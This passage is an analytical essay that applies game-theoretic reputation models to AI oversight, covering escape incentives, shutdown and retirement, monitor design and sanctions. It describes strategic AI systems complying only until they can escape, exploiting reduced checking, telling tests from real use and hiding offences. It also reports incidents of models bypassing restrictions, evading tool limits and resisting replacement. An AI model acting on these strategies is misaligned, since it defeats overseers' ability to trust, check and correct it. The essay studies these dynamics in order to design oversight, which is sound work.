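Even an ideal strategic player behaves well only while its conduct can affect its future. Suppose everyone knows that oversight of a system will end after a certain period and that nobody will shut it down before then. A strategic system will exploit its overseers' trust in the last period, so they will trust it then only if its reputation is at least 90%.

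A system with an initial reputation of 10% can reach 90% only if strategic systems begin to exploit at random before the end, much as the shop starts to share its market near the end of the chain-store game. This rise takes 21 periods without exploitation in which overseers expect 90% compliance. In this equilibrium, a strategic system complies until 21 periods before the last one and then begins to exploit at random. About 99% of strategic systems will have exploited at least once by the time the last period begins.

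Overseers lose this protection if only the system knows when it will be able to escape. A strategic system can then comply until that moment, so its reputation is no higher than when it started.

Escape is more tempting when the system would give up less by trying. Suppose an escaped system gets 3 per period and survives each period with probability 99%, so that a successful escape is worth 297 in total. Suppose also that a failed attempt counts as ordinary exploitation. In case A, compliance is worth 198, so a trusted system tries to escape only if its chance of success is above 66%. In case C, early shutdown leaves compliance worth only 1.33, so a chance of about one in 800 is enough.

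### What a commitment would have to withstand

Only something like the commitment type would still comply when escape was certain. To produce that type, training would have to create a disposition to comply that holds when nobody is checking, when the stakes are far higher than in any test, and when a user is trying to break it.

Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of a given behaviour before alignment training, some prompt will still trigger that behaviour afterwards. Taken literally, this rules out a model that complies whatever the prompt. But overseers in the trust game need only 90% compliance, so they could still trust a system that lapsed at random once in a thousand periods. Lapses would be much more dangerous if they fell in the few periods when exploiting did the most damage.

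*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training is very unlikely to produce a lasting commitment. The essay suggests that humans keep some promises even when they no longer benefit from doing so, because a general dislike of cheating was easier for evolution to produce than a precise calculation of when reputation matters. Training is a different process and would probably not produce the same shortcut. A system far more capable than its overseers would then also lack a practical reason to keep its word, because they could no longer punish it.

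The essay adds that a sincere commitment would not solve the problem, because people couldn't tell it from a false one. It compares them to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a working car from a broken one, and so cannot safely buy even from an honest dealer. The institute's researchers showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate by proving things about each other's behaviour, but humans cannot yet read a model's weights that way.

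The evolutionary part of this argument concerns what training would produce by default. Developers who deliberately train for good conduct may do better, and the 1989 theorem needs only a small probability that they have succeeded. But that small probability makes good conduct worthwhile for the system only while oversight lasts. Overseers who must rely on a system after it can escape their control need to be at least 90% sure that it is committed to good conduct. Its record will not make them that sure under pooling, where uncommitted systems behave the same way as committed ones.

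The essay accepts that weaker AI systems may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to behave like honourable people. But it expects this disposition to fail as a system becomes much more capable, and it doubts that a weaker system can make a promise on behalf of the stronger one it becomes. If so, the good record of today's model is weak evidence about a far more capable successor, even if today's model promises sincerely.

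## Who the overseers are, and how permanent a shutdown is

The theorems also assume that overseers care only about the current period. In Luo's version, a shutdown is permanent, and its probability can depend on what the system does. The assumption about overseers fits a customer who hires an agent for one job well. It doesn't fit developers and regulators, because they deal with the same model for months or years and expect to deal with its successors. They can run experiments that benefit them later, carry out punishments that are against their short-term interests, and bind themselves to rules.

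### Overseers who stay for the whole game

A lasting overseer would trust the system at once, avoiding the period of distrust described earlier, in which the first overseer restricts a system with a 10% reputation and the restriction ends the game 99 times in 100. The first overseer would lose 8 on average by trusting the system in that period, but a lasting overseer would also count what comes afterwards. If trusted, the system has a 73% chance of surviving the first period, and from then on it complies and brings the overseer about 99 in total. Trust is therefore worth 0.73 × 99 − 8, or about 64, to a lasting overseer, while restriction is worth about 1.

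But patience also creates a problem. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate it with an example adapted from a 1993 paper by Klaus Schmidt. The payoffs below are theirs, with one free number set to 7, but the labels are an interpretation for AI. The system's payoff is listed first.

| | Full freedom | Defensive use | Supervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bad conduct | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

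Suppose everyone expects the overseer to alternate between giving the system full freedom and supervising its use, while the system always behaves well. The overseer then averages 9.5 per period and the system only 1.5. The overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is strategic, a 10% chance that it always behaves well, and a 10% chance that it behaves well only as long as the overseer keeps to the pattern. If the overseer ever departed from the pattern, this last type would behave badly from then on.

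If the overseer granted full freedom in a period meant for supervision, it would get 10 instead of 9 in that period, so a short-run overseer would do so. But in later periods the overseer would get 10 with probability 90% and at most 1 otherwise, an average of no more than 9.1. A patient overseer therefore keeps to the pattern, supervising the system half the time even though it is certain of good conduct in every period.

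The clean record doesn't help because it only covers conduct under the existing pattern. The overseer fears how the system would react to more freedom, and never finds out. With these payoffs, a very patient overseer would take the risk only if the chance of the third type were below about 5.6%. Mailath and Samuelson also mention a similar example without that type, in which the strategic type itself punishes the overseer for departing from the pattern.

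Schmidt found that reputation works against a patient opponent in games of "conflicting interests", where the long-run player's best commitment already holds the opponent to the lowest payoff that anyone could force on it. The opponent then has no worse punishment to fear. The chain-store game is an example, because a competitor facing a shop that always fights can do no better than stay out and get 0. The trust game is not, because a compliant system gives the overseer 1, and the overseer could be held to 0.

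In 1996, Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas proved a weaker guarantee that covers more games. In the trust game, a compliant system's guaranteed payoff is only 0, because an overseer who restricts the system forever still gets as much as the overseer could secure anyway. A system that always exploits can get 1. So against patient opponents, these theorems support a reputation for toughness better than one for good service. They also require the long-run player to be far more patient than its opponent, whereas a developer usually expects to outlast each of its models.

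Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer observed in 1996 that if the long-run player sees its opponent's choices imperfectly, it will sometimes react as if the opponent had broken the pattern, so the opponent can learn how it reacts to a break. A developer could get the same information by varying a model's permissions at random in contained tests.

In Schmidt's example, the experiment can do the player lasting harm because the third type never forgives. Unlike that player, a developer that has saved the weights can give one copy full freedom, watch what it does, and go back to a copy with no memory of the experiment. The result is informative only if the copy being tested believes its freedom is real.

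### Four kinds of shutdown

People use "shutdown" for several actions that differ in how much they stop and whether anyone can undo them.

| Action | What stops | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights | Every use of the model | Nobody, unless a copy survives |
| Retiring the model | Access for customers | The developer |
| Suspending a permission | One ability, tool or market | Whoever suspended it |
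| Replacing a version | The old version's work under the product's name | Usually the operator |

Only deletion matches Luo's exit exactly, but routine retirement is much more common. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a documentation page for customers, the company regularly retires older models as safer and more capable ones launch, and requests to a retired model fail. Some partner platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another.

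In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. It retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. One of its reasons for keeping the weights is that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything they had seen at other AI labs.

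Retirement doesn't always end access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company kept this model available partly because of its character, and doesn't commit to doing the same for others.

One might expect a reversible shutdown to be a weaker incentive than a permanent one. In Luo's model, that depends on who gets to come back. Let x be the value to the system of whatever follows a shutdown, such as a chance of returning to work, and suppose that x is the same for every system. If the system complies, overseers trust it, and it survives each period with probability s, its total value V satisfies

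V = s(2 + V) + (1 − s)x, so V = 2s/(1 − s) + x.

The first term is the value without any chance of return. The same calculation adds x to the value of exploiting, so the comparison between the two doesn't change. This relies on Luo's assumption that the system is perfectly patient. An impatient system would prefer to reach x sooner, which could favour exploiting.

Incentives change if a system's chance of returning depends on its record. In case B, where the developer replaces models quickly regardless of how the models behave, exploiting was slightly better than complying. If the developer restored 3% of retired models with clean records to their old position and never restored an offender, compliance would become the better choice under both trust and restriction. Preserving weights makes such a reward possible, but a developer would have to announce the rule in advance and models would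 have to believe it.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, objects to current retirement practice altogether. It reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, in ways that damage them. Anthropic says that it addresses shutdown-avoidant behaviour partly through training, so the change in attitude could also come from training aimed at that result. Either way, the threat of retirement is probably a weaker incentive for the newer models.

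### Who has the power to withdraw a model

Governments can also take a model out of use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass.

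The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic then restored access gradually and added a new classifier to block exploit attempts (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The models were therefore out of service for less than three weeks before Anthropic began restoring them. If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension also had little to do with any difference between Fable 5 and the models that stayed in service, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

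The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it doesn't comply. None of these measures requires deleting the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission has required deletion in some cases. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, required the company to delete facial-recognition models that it had developed from users' photos. The FTC acted because of how the company had treated its users, which the models could not have changed by behaving well.

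### What overseers did after real incidents

The recent incidents with Claude models led to much milder responses than shutdown. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI cybersecurity evaluation discussed earlier, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

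In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a second group of incidents. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

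This response makes a repeat less likely, but it is a poor incentive. It applies to every model in the company's evaluations, including those that did nothing wrong, so a model can't avoid it by behaving well. It also makes tests less informative, because live web access is then found only in real use, and a model that can tell real use from a test can defeat screening.

Concealment appears to matter when overseers judge how serious an incident is. In a September assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. It noted that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but an outside overseer would probably weigh the same considerations.

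The withdrawal of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, became permanent. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company hadn't at first shown them the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a criminal fine of $500,000.

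None of this ended the project. During 2024 Cruise put cars with human safety drivers back on the road in several cities. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The car's conduct had set off the investigation, and the company's lack of candour had contributed to the suspension. These causes are hard to separate completely from the owner's financial reasons, because a year of suspended service made the business more expensive to build. But a better safety record alone might not have changed General Motors' decision.

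### Checking less as trust grows

Most trust in AI systems grows without any formal decision, as overseers check the systems less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in checking. In its model, two players meet repeatedly, and checking whether the other has cooperated lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player checks every round until the partner's cooperative acts outnumber its uncooperative ones by a set threshold. It then checks each round only with some probability p, and returns to checking every round if it catches the partner failing to cooperate.

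Perret and colleagues simulate a population in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. Reduced checking promotes cooperation most strongly when the temptation to misbehave is high. It also helps when players make occasional mistakes. Two players who check everything and retaliate can stop cooperating after a single mistake, while a player who checks less may never notice it.

One strategy, designed to exploit this kind of trust, cooperates until it reaches the threshold and then misbehaves in every round. As long as the overseer checks everything, such a system looks exactly like a good one.

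The trust game gives an idea of how many checks an overseer needs. Suppose the overseer checks a trusted system with probability p and restricts it permanently once it catches an offence. The system then does best to comply if

p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,

the same threshold as in Levine's trap, or just over 1% of tasks when δ is 0.99. But that figure assumes a system that responds to incentives. One that exploits regardless would do so about 100 times before the overseer caught it, at a cost of 9 each time.

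It therefore makes sense to set the rate of checks by the damage an undeterred system could do. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 tasks to assign, loses 0.05 on each check, and faces a 10% chance that the system is one that exploits whenever it is trusted. If the overseer checks a share p of tasks, the expected loss from exploitation is 0.1 × 9/p, and the loss from checking is about 0.05 × 1,000 × p. The total is lowest when the overseer checks 13% of tasks. If the chance of such a system is only 1%, a tenth as high, the best rate is 4%, which is still about a third as high. Under pooling, a clean record does not justify checking less.

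Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions also relaxes its checks in stages. If a physician reviewed 100 patients' prescriptions and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Such a record is useful evidence of competence if later patients resemble the earlier ones, but it would be weaker evidence about a system that knew the schedule and had a motive to behave well until the checks were relaxed.

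Users of AI agents seem to relax in some of the same ways. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have switched from approving steps in advance to watching for trouble. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who distrust an agent are likely to stop using it.

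Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the idea of trust as reduced checking to users and AI developers. A developer can build an unsafe system or, at extra cost, a safe one, and regulators may penalise unsafe systems. Over time, the model settles into one of three states: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everyone uses, or safe systems that everyone uses. The third state requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checking must take little enough effort that users do it at least occasionally.

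Their payoffs show why users' vigilance isn't enough. Suppose each round of use brings a developer 4, safety costs 1, there is no penalty, and a user stays for up to ten rounds. If users check every round, a safe developer earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one earns 4 once and then loses the user, which averages 0.4 per round over the ten rounds. Developers therefore build safe systems. But once all systems are safe, users who don't check do better than those who do, and others copy them. An unsafe developer can then earn 4 per round, 1 more than a safe one. A penalty above 1 removes that advantage even when nobody is checking.

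How much to check also depends on the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade or deleting a database, need stricter control than reversible ones such as drafting an email. A count of clean tasks doesn't reflect this difference. An agent that has drafted 10,000 emails without incident has shown very little about how it would handle a database. Tomašev and colleagues also note that people quickly withdraw established trust in automation after an unexpected error. Overseers who react hastily can remove a good system, so it helps to decide beforehand how to respond.

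### Designing the rules

A developer or regulator that expects to stay can choose its sanctions in advance. Permanent shutdown is rarely necessary for deterrence. In the trust game, exploiting a trusting overseer gains the system 1, and each later period of restriction costs it 1. If overseers catch a fraction d of offences and restrict the system for k periods each time, a very patient system complies when

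d × k > 1.

At a detection rate of 10%, a restriction of eleven periods is enough to deter an offence. A system that expects only five more periods can't lose eleven, so such restrictions won't deter it unless overseers catch more than a fifth of its offences.

Shutdown is more useful against systems that sanctions don't deter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is of this kind, and that such systems offend in 5% of periods while others offend by accident in 1%. If overseers count only the offences, the probability that sanctions won't work rises to 36% after the first, 74% after the second and 93% after the third. They could restrict the system after the first two and retire it after the third.

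Such leniency can leave a dangerous system running. In the trust game, the overseer loses 27 over three offences, but waiting for the third would be reckless where a single one could be catastrophic. A temporary suspension is a reasonable response to weak evidence because overseers can reverse it. But an idle system produces no new evidence, so the suspension should come with an end date or a set of tests. If overseers keep a dangerous model's weights, someone could steal them or put the model back into use.

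Overseers also have to choose whether to publish the grounds for shutdown. A system can respond to a rule only if it has some idea what the rule is, whether from training, from its prompt or from what happened to earlier models. Publishing the grounds also lets outsiders check whether overseers keep to them. However, it shows a strategic system exactly how far it can go, and overseers may feel bound to tolerate harmful conduct that the rules don't cover. They could reduce this problem by limiting permanent measures to the published grounds and reserving the right to suspend a system on other grounds while they investigate.

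Fewer false alarms would let well-behaved systems last longer. If a monitor flags 1% of compliant periods and 50% of exploitative ones, and one flag leads to shutdown, a compliant system lasts about 100 periods on average and one that always exploits lasts two. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates has to confirm each flag, the compliant system lasts about 10,000 periods and the exploitative one lasts four. The overseer therefore suffers two more acts of exploitation from each bad system, a loss of 18 in the trust game.

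That looks worthwhile, but two monitors built from similar models would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The benefit is also modest if the developer can easily replace a wrongly retired model. And even two more acts of exploitation would be too many if one could do irreparable harm.

Overseers can also give credit for reported errors. Suppose they catch 10% of unreported offences and restrict the system for 30 periods when they do, an expected loss of 3. If a reported offence brings two periods of restriction, a system that has offended does better to report it. It still loses more than the 1 it gained, so the credit doesn't make exploitation worthwhile. If overseers gave the same sanction for reported and unreported offences, the system would do better to stay silent and take the 10% risk.

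But a report is also evidence about the system. An undeterred system could offend, report the offence, accept the two periods and offend again. Overseers can guard against this by counting reported offences towards permanent retirement, but then a system with two offences on record has a strong reason to hide a third.
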